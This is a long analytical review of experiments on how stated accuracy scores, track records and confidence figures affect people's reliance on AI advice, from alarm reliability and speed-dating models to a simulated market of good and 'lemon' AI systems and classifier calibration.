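An adviser's rating can come from experience instead of a label. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form a view of an adviser and then revise it asymmetrically, which suggests a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

It is reasonable for trust to fall somewhat more after a wrong answer than it rises after a right one. Suppose the reviewer thinks that an adviser is right either 95% of the time or 60% of the time. A wrong answer is eight times as likely from the weaker adviser (40% against 5%), but a right answer is only about 1.6 times as likely from the stronger one (95% against 60%). She would need four or five right answers to offset one wrong answer. Her trust in an adviser introduced as excellent should therefore fall quickly after an error. To show that people overreact, an experiment would have to compare their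 changes in trust with a calculation like this one.

*Advice-taking in the Dates task* set out to replicate experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), which found that people who received feedback on who was right preferred accurate advisers, while people who received none preferred advisers who agreed with them. Agreement is a fair clue to an adviser's accuracy if a person is usually right herself, but it can't help her find an adviser who would correct her mistakes.

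### Alarms and probability matching

For an alarm system, the system-level score is the share of its alarms that are genuine. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on another task while alarms of differing reliability sounded. About nine in ten responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine, which psychologists call probability matching. The others responded to nearly all the alarms or hardly any.

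Under the step rule, matching is a poor policy for someone with no other information. If 75% of alarms are genuine, she makes the right decision 75% of the time by responding to all of them, but only 62.5% of the time by responding to a random 75%.

Differences between people's thresholds can't explain these results, because most individual students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. Another possible explanation is that responding to an alarm interrupts other work. If missing a genuine alarm is three times as bad as responding to a false one, a student should respond whenever more than 25% of alarms are genuine. This changes the threshold, but she should still respond to every alarm when reliability is above it and to none when reliability is below it. If each further interruption does more damage than the last, she may be right to respond to only some alarms, but there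 is no reason why that share should equal the alarms' reliability.

A better reason to vary the response is that people often have other evidence, such as a gauge or a view of the machine. The table shows how often someone should respond if ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one are equally bad. In the table, d′ is the signal-detection measure of how well the other evidence distinguishes true alarms from false ones.

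| Other evidence | Best response rate, 25% genuine | Best response rate, 75% genuine | Right decisions, 75% genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Moderate (d′ of 1) | 11% | 89% | 78% |
| Strong (d′ of 2) | 21% | 79% | 87% |
| Perfect | 25% | 75% | 100% |

So a person with other evidence is right to respond to some alarms and not others. But her response rate should equal the alarms' reliability only if that evidence is perfect. With weaker evidence, her rate should be closer to 0% or 100%. A response rate of 75% could therefore reflect perfect discrimination or random choice, and a researcher has to check which alarms the person responded to. The same check would identify someone who mistakenly thinks she has found a pattern in a random sequence.

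Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had participants use a combat identification aid in a simulation. Such an aid helps a soldier decide whether a target is friendly, typically by sending a signal that friendly equipment answers. If nothing answers, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed. Participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately to the aid's reliability when the researchers told them what it was. A stated figure can therefore improve reliance, at least when it describes the signal that the person has to interpret.

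### What carries over to AI outputs

AI studies took their basic procedure from this work, including asking people for an answer before showing them advice and then measuring how far they move. The earlier results also make it reasonable to expect that people will follow a source more when its rating is higher, but still favour their own answer. The car experiments suggest that a high score on an AI report may lead a reviewer to give less weight to the rest of the file. She may also give less weight to a score that the system's own developer measured, as the students did with the seller's friend.

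The size of the effects is much less likely to transfer to AI outputs. Yaniv's advisers were fellow students, so the best weight to put on their advice was near one half. An AI system may be far more accurate than its user, or may repeat the user's errors because both relied on the same records. Yaniv's explanation for discounting may also apply less to an AI report that gives its reasons. Harvey and Fischer's judges could share responsibility with a human adviser, but a reviewer who signs off a faulty AI report may have to answer for it alone.

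An operator who learns that 75% of alarms are genuine knows how often the signal is right where she works, but a reviewer who learns that an AI system scored 90% on a test set still has to judge whether the test resembled her cases. An alarm also makes one simple claim, while an AI fault report makes many, and the reviewer can check some of them against the records before deciding whether to believe the rest.

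## Experiments that state an AI system's accuracy

Researchers can test how a stated accuracy changes people's behaviour by varying only that figure and keeping the AI system's answers the same. Yin and colleagues did this with their speed-dating models in three experiments with almost 3,800 people.

### The same predictions under different labels

The first experiment had 1,994 participants, all US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read forty profiles of people who had been on a speed date. The profiles included details such as the person's age and field of study, what they valued in a partner, and how they had rated their date on qualities such as sincerity and fun. For each profile, the participant predicted whether the person wanted to see the date again, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer.

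About a fifth of the participants learned nothing at first about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large data set, and saw that figure again with every prediction. About half the people shown each figure earned ten cents for every correct final answer, on top of a flat $1.50.

During the first twenty tasks, participants did not learn whether any answer was right. They followed the model more when the label stated a higher accuracy. In the rounded averages given by He and colleagues, people without a label switched to the model's answer in about 30% of disagreements, and their final answers matched the model's in about 75% of cases. Labels of 60% and 70% left these figures much the same, while labels of 90% and 95% raised agreement to about 80%. If people rarely dropped an answer that the model had confirmed, this implies that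 they switched in about 45% of disagreements under the two highest labels. The bonus, worth up to $4, made no detectable difference.

The apparent step between 70% and 90% may reflect how unevenly Yin and colleagues spaced their labels. Those two labels are twenty points apart, while 60% and 70% are ten apart and 90% and 95% are five apart, so a smooth response could produce much the same pattern. The lower labels also weren't quite interchangeable, because among people without a bonus, switching differed reliably between 60% and 70%.

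If there is a step, it comes at too high an accuracy for most of these participants. Only 68 of the 1,994 were as accurate as the model, which was right in 80% of the first twenty tasks. Of the 400 or so people who saw the 70% label, only 30 scored above 70% but below 80%. So roughly nine in ten scored no higher than 70%, and would have done at least as well by always following a model with that accuracy. But people who saw the 70% label kept their own answer in most disagreements, as did those who saw a 90% label. Participants didn't yet know how well they were doing, and may have overestimated their own accuracy.

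### Stated accuracy after people see results

After twenty tasks, every participant saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% whatever its label. In the next twenty tasks, the labels still affected how often people switched, but less than before. They accounted for 6.1% of the variation in people's switch fractions in the first half (η² = 0.061) and 1.4% in the second.

The differences between groups only roughly halved, assuming that people with the same label varied about as much as before. The share of variation fell by more than three-quarters because it grows with the square of those differences. He and colleagues write that the observed accuracy "canceled out" the effect of the label, but this goes too far, because people with the 60% label still switched less often than some of the groups with labels of 90% or 95%.

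It was reasonable to keep giving the label some weight, because a score of 80% on 20 tasks is weak evidence against a label of either 90% or 70%. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of the 20 right about 13% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time will get 16 or more right about 24% of the time. If someone had measured the 90% on 500 similar cases, adding the 20 new ones would lower it only to 89.6%. The new results deserve much more weight if the cases might differ from those in the test. They did differ in this experiment, since the model was also right 80% of the time in the second half, but participants could not have known this.

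People also switched more in the second half than in the first under every label. The increase was small enough to be due to chance among those who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. This group should have lost trust if they had simply compared the observed figure with the stated one. Yin and colleagues think people more likely compared the model's accuracy with their own. For example, 146 people with the 60% label had scored above 60% but below the model's 80%. Their switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points if they had no bonus and by 11 if they had one.

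Participants could have learned from the feedback screen that the model was good or that they were not good at the task, and the experiment can't separate the two. Every group received the feedback, so some of the rise could have come from practice or fatigue.

### Poor and perfect records

Yin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 757 new participants, using only the labels 60% and 90%. They chose the tasks so that half the participants saw the model score 55% on the first twenty tasks and half saw it score 100%. Before the feedback, people with the higher label switched more in both groups. The label still affected switching after a perfect score, but Yin and colleagues could no longer detect an effect after a score of 55%.

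The poor score is consistent with the 60% label, because a model that is right 60% of the time has about a 40% chance of getting 11 or fewer out of 20 right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 17,000. People who saw this score had good reason to stop believing the 90% label, and if they did, both groups would expect similar accuracy.

A perfect score should also have discredited the 60% label, since a model that is right 60% of the time gets twenty out of twenty right only about once in 27,000 attempts. Yet people still followed the model less when it carried that label. A low label may therefore keep its influence after good results more than a high label does after bad ones. The evidence is thin, because the two halves of the experiment used different tasks and a later comparison, with a wider gap between the labels, found that they did have an effect after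 a poor score.

That comparison comes from the third experiment, in which 1,042 people saw an accuracy label of 50% or 90%. The model's accuracy on the first twenty tasks was 55%, 80% or 100%, but everyone saw the same predictions on the last twenty, which isolates the effect of the model's record in a way the first experiment couldn't. People switched to the model's predictions more often in the last twenty tasks if it had done better in the first twenty, whichever label they had seen. The label also had an effect, whatever the model's record. People evidently combined the two figures, and seeing twenty results on one summary screen was enough to change how they used the label.

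### A 75% label on loan decisions

He and colleagues suspected that people might follow AI systems too little because they don't understand what a percentage accuracy means. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, each described by twelve features such as income and credit history. After giving a first answer, 87 people saw only the AI's recommendation, and 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The other 102 read the same figure with a comparison, which was that the system was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast, as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid, or as reliable as French trains at running on time.

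The 75% label had no detectable effect on reliance. People who saw it were right 55% of the time, compared with 54% for those who didn't. This fits the first speed-dating experiment, where labels of up to 70% changed little. But the 75% experiment was only large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect about the size of the one Yin and colleagues found across all five of their conditions, which included labels of 90% and 95%. A single 75% label could easily have a smaller effect, which the experiment was not designed to detect.

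The comparisons didn't help either, and people who saw them were right only 48% of the time. According to He and colleagues, the comparisons may have made people more aware that the system could fail, but neither agreement nor switching fell by a statistically reliable amount. Another difficulty, judging by participants' comments, was that one person distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the system, and several knew nothing about French trains. Even familiar comparisons didn't change reliance, and showing each person several comparisons didn't improve it in a follow-up study of 248 people.

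If understanding was the obstacle, people who were comfortable with numbers should have gained more from a percentage. He and colleagues measured numeracy with a questionnaire. The switch fraction was 39% for the most numerate quarter of participants, 44% for the middle half and 41% for the least numerate quarter, differences that could easily be due to chance.

Overall, participants were right 52% of the time, while the AI was right on seven of the ten applications. Participants' final answers matched the AI's about 70% of the time. The average participant therefore agreed with about 4.6 of the AI's seven correct recommendations (66%) and 2.4 of its three wrong ones (80%). Someone who agreed with seven recommendations picked at random would have been right 58% of the time. Participants probably did worse because they and the AI misjudged the same applications, so they agreed with its errors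 from the start.

He and colleagues conclude that people probably followed the AI too little because they overestimated their own ability. This is plausible, since twenty people who did the task without AI in a pilot study were right only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. But the main study didn't ask participants how accurate they thought they were, so it didn't test this explanation directly.

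### Labels that contradict people's expectations

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether a stated accuracy matters mainly when it contradicts how good people already expect an AI system to be. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. The real one must answer questions truthfully, and the other two may lie. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was genuine in each. They then saw an AI system's guesses and could keep their own or switch.

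The AI, a system built on GPT-4, had picked the genuine contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues made three advisers out of it by choosing which transcripts to show. The poor adviser was right on one of five transcripts (20%), the middling adviser on two (40%) and the good adviser on three (60%). A random guess would be right 33% of the time. Only some participants learned their adviser's accuracy.

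The theory behind the experiment is the step rule, except that people who don't know the AI's accuracy have to use the accuracy they expect. Disclosure should therefore change a person's decision only if her own accuracy lies between the AI accuracy she expected and the accuracy disclosed. Suppose she is right 45% of the time and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time. She would follow all three advisers if their accuracy were hidden, but only the good one if it were disclosed.

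The results largely agree with this prediction. People followed the good adviser about equally often whether or not they knew its accuracy, and were right significantly more often than on their own. People who didn't know the poor adviser's accuracy followed it and were right significantly less often than on their own, and disclosure prevented this loss. Disclosure also reduced reliance on the middling adviser, but with or without it, people's final accuracy did not reliably differ from their accuracy on their own. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how accurate they thought the AI was, and concluded that when the accuracy was hidden, people relied too much on the weaker advisers entirely because they overestimated how accurate those advisers were.

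The comparison between hidden and disclosed accuracy is fair because both groups saw the same adviser and the same transcripts. Comparing one adviser with another is harder because the advisers differed in how hard their cases were as well as in accuracy. Without advice, people did worse than chance on the poor adviser's transcripts and better than chance on the others.

Participants also couldn't make full use of a very low stated accuracy. If the AI is right only 20% of the time, each of the two contestants it didn't pick has, on average, a 40% chance of being genuine. A participant whose first guess matched the AI's would therefore have done better to switch to another contestant, but the rules allowed participants only to keep their guess or take the AI's.

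None of the three advisers was clearly better than people expected, so the experiment can't show whether an unexpectedly high figure would raise reliance. The speed-dating results suggest it would. People treated an unlabelled model much like one labelled 60% or 70% accurate, as they would if they expected roughly that accuracy, and they followed it more when they read that it was 90% accurate.

### Distorted percentages and the wording of a score

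People may also respond to a percentage as if it were a different number. When people choose between gambles, they tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are and small ones as larger. A probability weighting function describes this distortion by converting a stated probability into the weight it receives in a decision. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a widely used version in 1992, as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options:

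weight of p = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

In this formula, p is the stated probability and γ (gamma) sets the amount of distortion. If γ is 1, the weight equals the stated probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gambles in which people could win money. With that value, a stated 90% gives a numerator of 0.938 and a denominator of 1.318, for a weight of 71%. A stated 20% gives 0.375 and 1.437, for a weight of 26%. The table applies the same calculation to other labels.

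| Stated accuracy | Weight in the decision (γ = 0.61) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 95% | 79% |

Suppose the reviewer thinks, from experience rather than from a printed percentage, that she is right 70% of the time. If she distorts only the AI's figure, she won't follow a system labelled 80% and will only just follow one labelled 90%. A group of people like her would produce a step between 70% and 90%, much like the one in the speed-dating data. But if she distorts her own 70% too, it counts as 53% and the step moves back to 70%, because the function never changes which of two figures is larger. Distortion also wouldn't make a very poor adviser worth following. In the lie-detection task, a stated 20% would count as 26%, which is still below the 33% that a random guess achieves.

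The function implies that people would follow an AI system more if its label gave its error rate instead of its accuracy. A developer could label the same system "correct 80% of the time" or "incorrect 20% of the time". People would treat the 80% chance of a correct answer as 61%, but they would treat the 20% chance of an error as 26%, which leaves 74% for a correct answer.

Research on framing, the effect of describing the same fact in different words, suggests the opposite. In a 1988 experiment, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated minced beef more favourably when its label said 75% lean than when it said 25% fat. Mentioning errors might put people off an AI system in the same way. Yin and colleagues and He and colleagues always stated how often the system was right, so their results can't show which effect is stronger. An experiment would have to tell some people a system's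 success rate and others the same system's error rate.

It is also doubtful whether a curve estimated from gambles applies to AI advice. Tversky and Kahneman's figure came from 25 graduate students. A small study in which each person makes many choices can describe those people well, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about everyone else. Suppose 20 people have an average γ of 0.6, and individuals typically differ from this by 0.2. The margin of error on the average would be about ±0.09, so the weight people give to a stated 90% could be anywhere from about 61% to 77%.

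More participants would solve that problem but would not remove the difference between the tasks. In a gamble, the stated chance is the real chance, and the person has no other information about the outcome. The reviewer has her own view of the case and may doubt that the stated 90% accuracy applies to it. If she treats it as 70% because her cases are harder than the test set, she is being careful. But a curve fitted to her choices would make this caution look like the distortion that makes people undervalue a good bet.

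### The same kind of figure for an algorithm and a person

People may respond differently to a stated accuracy when it describes an algorithm instead of a human adviser. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, had reason to expect this because even a high accuracy rate reminds people that the adviser is sometimes wrong, and earlier studies had found that people often punish algorithms more than humans for mistakes.

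Participants in the experiment imagined that they owned a house. They estimated its value from photographs, details of the house and the prices of similar properties. They then saw an estimate from either an estate agent called Val Jones or an algorithm called eValEstate, and gave a final figure. Some participants also learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell the house, while others needed it for a loan application, where they could expect somebody to question it.

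When people were deciding whether to sell, a stated accuracy rate led them to give more weight to advice from both the estate agent and the algorithm. When they were filling in the loan application, it increased the weight they gave to the estate agent's advice but had much less effect on the weight they gave to the algorithm's. Aghazadeh and colleagues think people examine an adviser more critically when they have to justify a figure, and that an imperfect accuracy rate then draws their attention to the algorithm's errors.

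But people who saw no accuracy rate already gave the algorithm more weight for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are objective, which is useful to someone whose estimate others will check. In a further experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the estate agent more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate. So the accuracy rate may have added little for the loan application because people already thought well of the algorithm, whether or not they worried about its errors.

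The experiment can't show whether people gave either adviser the right weight, because a general accuracy rate doesn't determine how much weight a numerical estimate should get. The result still matters for someone like the reviewer, who has to defend the reports she approves. Most experiments on AI advice are closer to the decision to sell a house, since participants don't have to justify their choices to anyone.

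### What identical predictions can prove

All these experiments fit the explanation that a stated accuracy has a clear effect when it differs from what people would otherwise have assumed, and little effect when it doesn't. Labelling the speed-dating model as 60% or 70% accurate changed little compared with giving no label, and a label of 75% changed little for the loan system. Disclosing accuracy reduced reliance on the advisers that were worse than people expected and left reliance on the good one unchanged. However, only Bhattacharya and colleagues measured what people expected. Expectations also depend on the task, and people may now expect more from AI systems than they did when these experiments took place, so a label of 70% that had no effect in 2019 might now put people off.

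Even when a stated accuracy changes what people believe about an AI, it may not change how much they rely on it by much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from 160 photographs how likely each person was to be over 21, and the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to an AI's recommendations. Participants who thought the AI was ten percentage points more accurate gave it only about 0.03 more weight. Those who were more confident in their own judgements gave it less. These are correlations between people, so they don't show that raising someone's opinion of an AI would have the same effect.

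The speed-dating experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect because the labels were random and the predictions were identical. In ordinary use, a system with a higher score usually also gives different answers, so the effect of the score is hard to isolate.

Whether people used the labels well can't be tested when the predictions are identical under every label. The model was equally accurate on these tasks whatever its label, so someone who knew this would have done best to rely on it in the same way each time. A participant who ignored a model labelled 60% because she thought she could do better acted sensibly on the information she had, but she lost accuracy. To test whether scores help people choose when to rely on AI, an experiment has to include systems whose actual accuracy differs, as the lie-detection experiment did.

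The method also removes the cases where a 95% model and a 60% model give different answers, which account for the gap in their scores. No participant in the first experiment saw any of these cases. If people can recognise some of the better model's answers as better, the same label might have a larger effect in practice, or people might need it less.

Researchers can't tell from a switch fraction why people switch too rarely. Guo and colleagues distinguish between someone who misjudges how accurate the AI is and someone who judges it correctly but follows the wrong rule, perhaps because she values the outcomes differently than the researcher assumed. A participant who keeps her own answer when a model labelled 90% accurate disagrees might doubt the label, overrate her own accuracy, or believe the label and still prefer to make her own mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers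 would have to ask people how accurate they think the AI is on the cases in front of them, and how accurate they think they are.

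## Choosing among AI systems with different ratings

Suppose the reviewer's company offers her three AI systems that draft fault reports, with stated accuracies of 75%, 85% and 92%. She can pick the best one by choosing the highest number. To decide whether to use it, she has to compare that number with her own accuracy, which isn't on any label. If she doubts all the scores and treats the 92% as 65%, she will still pick the right system, but she won't use it if she thinks she is right 70% of the time.

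### A market with lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied both decisions in a simulated market. They based the market on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car trade, in which sellers know which cars are "lemons" and buyers don't.

The 330 participants, recruited online, each made thirty yes-or-no decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They had to choose whether to delegate before seeing the system's answer, so they couldn't weigh it against their own. After each decision, they learned whether it was right. They earned £2.50 plus ten pence for each correct decision. The ten systems changed every round, so participants couldn't find a good one and stay with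 it.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Two-thirds of the lemons had an accuracy score of about 65%. The rest scored about 90%, like all the good systems, but poor training data made them unreliable outside the test. Three groups of 50 participants saw no information, and another three groups of 50 saw the accuracy scores. Only 30 people, all in the market with nine lemons, saw both the accuracy scores and a data quality score that revealed every lemon.

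Nobody told participants how many lemons there were, but they knew that a third of lemons had a high accuracy score. Someone who saw the scores could therefore work out the number of lemons by counting the low ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the value of a high score:

chance that a high-rated system is good = good systems ÷ (good systems + high-rated lemons)

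With six lemons, this is 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 67%, and a high-rated system picked at random will be right 65% of the time. The table gives the accuracy people could expect from delegating.

| Lemons among ten systems | No information | Accuracy scores | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. Someone that accurate should always delegate if there are three lemons. If there are six, she should delegate only if she can see accuracy scores, and if there are nine, only if she can see both scores. Their published payoffs differ slightly from these figures in two of the markets, but the best choices are the same.

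### Better choices, but no more delegation

The accuracy scores helped people avoid lemons. The next table shows how often people who delegated picked a lemon, and how often they would have picked one by choosing at random among the high-rated systems.

| Lemons among ten systems | Picked a lemon, no information | Picked a lemon, accuracy scores | Random high-rated choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 6% | 13% |
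| 6 | 57% | 35% | 33% |
| 9 | 92% | 85% | 75% |

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less well as lemons became more common, picking a lemon 15 percentage points too often when there were six and 55 points too often when there were nine. They seem to have calculated these gaps by comparing people's choices with the high-rated lemons' share of all ten systems (20% and 30%). But someone who avoids low-rated systems chooses only among the high-rated ones, and lemons made up two of those six systems in the first market and three of four in the second. By that standard, people chose about as well as they could with six lemons and picked a lemon about ten points too often with nine. Most of the decline occurred because a high score is weaker evidence of quality when most of the systems that have it are lemons. With three lemons, people did better than the accuracy scores alone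 can explain.

With three lemons, people got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten decisions when they saw scores, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing better systems, because the scores had no detectable effect on how often people delegated. Whether or not they saw scores, people delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine.

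The market with six lemons is the most informative, because the scores should have made delegation worthwhile where it otherwise wasn't. People used the scores to choose a system but not to decide whether to delegate. The result is less certain with three lemons. The estimate there is also compatible with a large rise in delegation, and the share of people who delegated all ten decisions in a task rose by 16 percentage points.

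The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of a bad choice, because few poor systems on the market are likely to be right on only 15% of yes-or-no questions. That is much worse than a coin toss, and a user who noticed could get 85% right by reversing the system's answers.

### Why people left a 90% system unused

The 30 people who saw both scores could identify the one good system each time, yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions. They got about five fewer answers right out of thirty than if they had always delegated to the good system. They lost one of those five by delegating to bad systems, which they did in 8% of delegations, and the other four by making decisions themselves.

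Erlei and colleagues mention risk aversion as a possible reason. It is a poor explanation because delegating offered a higher chance of winning the same ten pence, and even a very cautious person should prefer a 90% chance of a prize to a 60% chance. The data don't support it either. Participants who rated themselves more willing to take risks delegated slightly less, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

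Misreading the scores doesn't explain much either. Everyone had passed a comprehension test, and people who saw both scores mostly picked the good system when they delegated. Even if people weighted the scores according to the probability weighting function fitted to gambles, they would treat a stated 90% as 71%, which is still more than most people could achieve alone.

Overconfidence is harder to rule out, since Erlei and colleagues didn't ask participants how accurate they thought their own decisions were. Keeping a decision made sense only if a participant thought she was at least 90% likely to get it right. She might reasonably think so about a few easy cases, but the earnings imply that participants were right on only about 60% of the decisions they kept, so they weren't keeping only the ones they knew. They also learned of each mistake as they made it.

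A wish to stay in control fits better because it doesn't require any false belief. People who enjoy exploring how technology works and people who were more familiar with the task delegated less, perhaps because they liked doing the work themselves. But the experiment didn't measure the wish for control directly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed more strongly that the AI would be right, but general trust in automation, which an accuracy score may do little to change, also predicted delegation.

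People may also have wanted to avoid the effort of searching. They had to move the pointer over each system to see its scores, and only one in ten was worth using, so finding it took five or six tries on average. This was a lot of effort for a better chance of winning ten pence. Erlei and colleagues could have tested this explanation by also showing both scores in the market with three lemons, where a good system was easy to find.

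### Ratings that rest on few cases

People have been choosing among rated products for much longer than among rated AI systems. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein) compared average user ratings with other measures of quality for 1,272 products in 120 categories. The ratings didn't agree well with *Consumer Reports* test scores and didn't predict resale prices. According to CU Boulder (2016), where the research took place, the product with the higher user rating performed better in only 57% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

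Many averages came from too few reviews to mean much, but buyers relied heavily on them and gave little weight to the number of reviews. *Imperfect Progress*, a published commentary on the study, argues that user reviews do help buyers judge quality, and notes that buyers combine them with other sources and that few consult *Consumer Reports*. This is a fair objection to using the magazine as the standard, but an average of six reviews is still unreliable.

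Ignoring the number of test cases in the same way could mislead someone choosing an AI system. Suppose one system scores 92% on 50 test cases and another scores 88% on 2,000. The margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points for the first score and 1.4 for the second, so the first system could easily be the worse one.

The highest score among several AI systems tends to overstate that system's accuracy. If ten systems are all right 85% of the time and each is tested on a different set of 50 cases, the best score will be about 92% on average. A buyer who picks that system will expect about seven points more accuracy than she gets. Small tests also produce more extreme scores than large ones, so a buyer who ignores test size will tend to pick systems tested on the fewest cases.

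### What people say they want

Conjoint survey experiments can show which features of an AI system people consider important, without asking them to use one. Researchers describe options whose features vary at random, then work out from people's choices how much each feature matters. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, used this method to study algorithms that forecast political events or reoffending. Several features that often worry scholars mattered little to the public. In related experiments, people trusted algorithms quite readily compared with other sources of advice, even when they read that humans did the task equally well.

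People who don't know how accurate a system is may guess from other features. *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* (Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) found that people preferred algorithms built on more data when the description didn't mention accuracy. The amount of data is a weak clue to accuracy, though, because a large data set can still be of poor quality.

Certification offers a simpler signal. Ferrario (2024) points out in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* that users can't run thousands of tests before they rely on a system, but they can look for a certificate from an auditor or regulator. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about such labels and surveyed 302 more, chosen to match the census. Labels increased people's stated trust and willingness to use AI, especially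 when the stakes were high. But labels were less able to settle interviewees' concerns about how well a system performs than their concerns about data privacy. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) report interviews in which trust in AI labels depended heavily on whether the labels were credible and easy to use. Interviewees disagreed about whether developers should be able to certify their own systems.

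In the lemon market, a high accuracy score worked much like a certificate that a third of the bad systems could get. When there were three bad systems, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good, but when there were nine, only one in four was. So a buyer also needs to know how common bad systems are, which she can't learn from a certificate.

Stated preferences and paid choices both suggest that people favour the option with better credentials, but they differ on how much people will then use it. Survey respondents say they trust algorithms and would be more willing to use a certified one, whereas participants in the lemon market withheld 42% of their decisions from a system they could see was excellent.

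Survey respondents may still have reported their preferences accurately. They compared algorithms with each other or with other people, while participants in the market compared an algorithm with themselves. In the earlier experiments on human advisers, people similarly averaged two other people's estimates sensibly but often ignored advice when they had their own estimate. Survey respondents also didn't have to search for a good system or give up a decision they might have enjoyed making. To separate these explanations, a study would have to ask people how often they would delegate to a 90% system and then pay them to make the same choice.

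### Showing several systems at once

The reviewer could also consult several systems instead of choosing one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people made fifty predictions each with advice from one, three or five AI systems, all 70% accurate. People did better with three systems than with one on two of the three tasks. When they predicted incomes, for example, their accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five systems brought no further gain.

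People responded strongly to agreement among the systems. In the income task, when the advice differed from their own answer, they switched to it 84% of the time if all three systems agreed and 44% if the systems were split. If the systems' errors were independent, unanimous advice would be right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority 70%, so people would be right to follow unanimous advice more often. But these systems had learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared some errors. When people were right and all three systems were wrong, they kept their own answer 21% of the time, compared with 60% when two of the three were wrong.

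People seem to divide the weight more evenly when the advice is numerical. In the experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people made forecasts for a city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. When they saw figures from both an official AI system and a personal AI assistant, they kept about a third of the weight on their own forecast, as they would if they considered all three equally precise. In some rounds, they could see the assistant's figure only by typing a code within a time limit, and some people didn't try. This suggests that even a little effort can stop people from using a source.

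Neither experiment gave the systems different accuracy scores, so they can't show whether people would give more weight to the better-rated of two systems. When scores differ, following the majority can be a mistake. Suppose a 90% accurate system disagrees with both the reviewer and a second system, who are each right 70% of the time. If all their errors are independent, the better system is right in 62% of such cases, so the reviewer should follow it even though it is outvoted.

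## Confidence scores on single predictions

The reviewer needs a score on each of a system's reports to decide which ones to doubt. Many AI systems can provide these scores because they calculate a probability while producing an answer.

### How a classifier produces a score

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to categories, such as breakdowns that the supplier's part caused and breakdowns that it didn't. Many neural networks do this by combining the details of a case into one raw number, positive or negative, and converting it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

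probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−raw number))

A raw number of 2 gives an 88% probability that the part is at fault, so the classifier's answer is "at fault" with 88% confidence. A raw number of −2 gives a 12% probability, so the answer is "not at fault", also with 88% confidence. Training pushes these probabilities towards the right answers, but only on the training cases. The formula doesn't ensure that 88% of the answers given with this confidence will be right on new cases.

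Suppose the classifier labels ten breakdowns and gets seven right. The table shows three possible sets of confidence scores for those ten answers.

| Answers | Correct | Calibrated scores | Overconfident scores | Underconfident scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 3 of 5 | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Other five | 4 of 5 | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| All ten | 7 of 10 | 70% on average | 80% on average | 60% on average |

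Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar scores, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error is zero for the calibrated scores and ten percentage points for each of the other two sets. A real measurement needs far more than ten cases, because one more correct answer in a group of five raises its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

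Calibration alone doesn't make scores useful, since a system that marked all ten answers 70% would be calibrated too.

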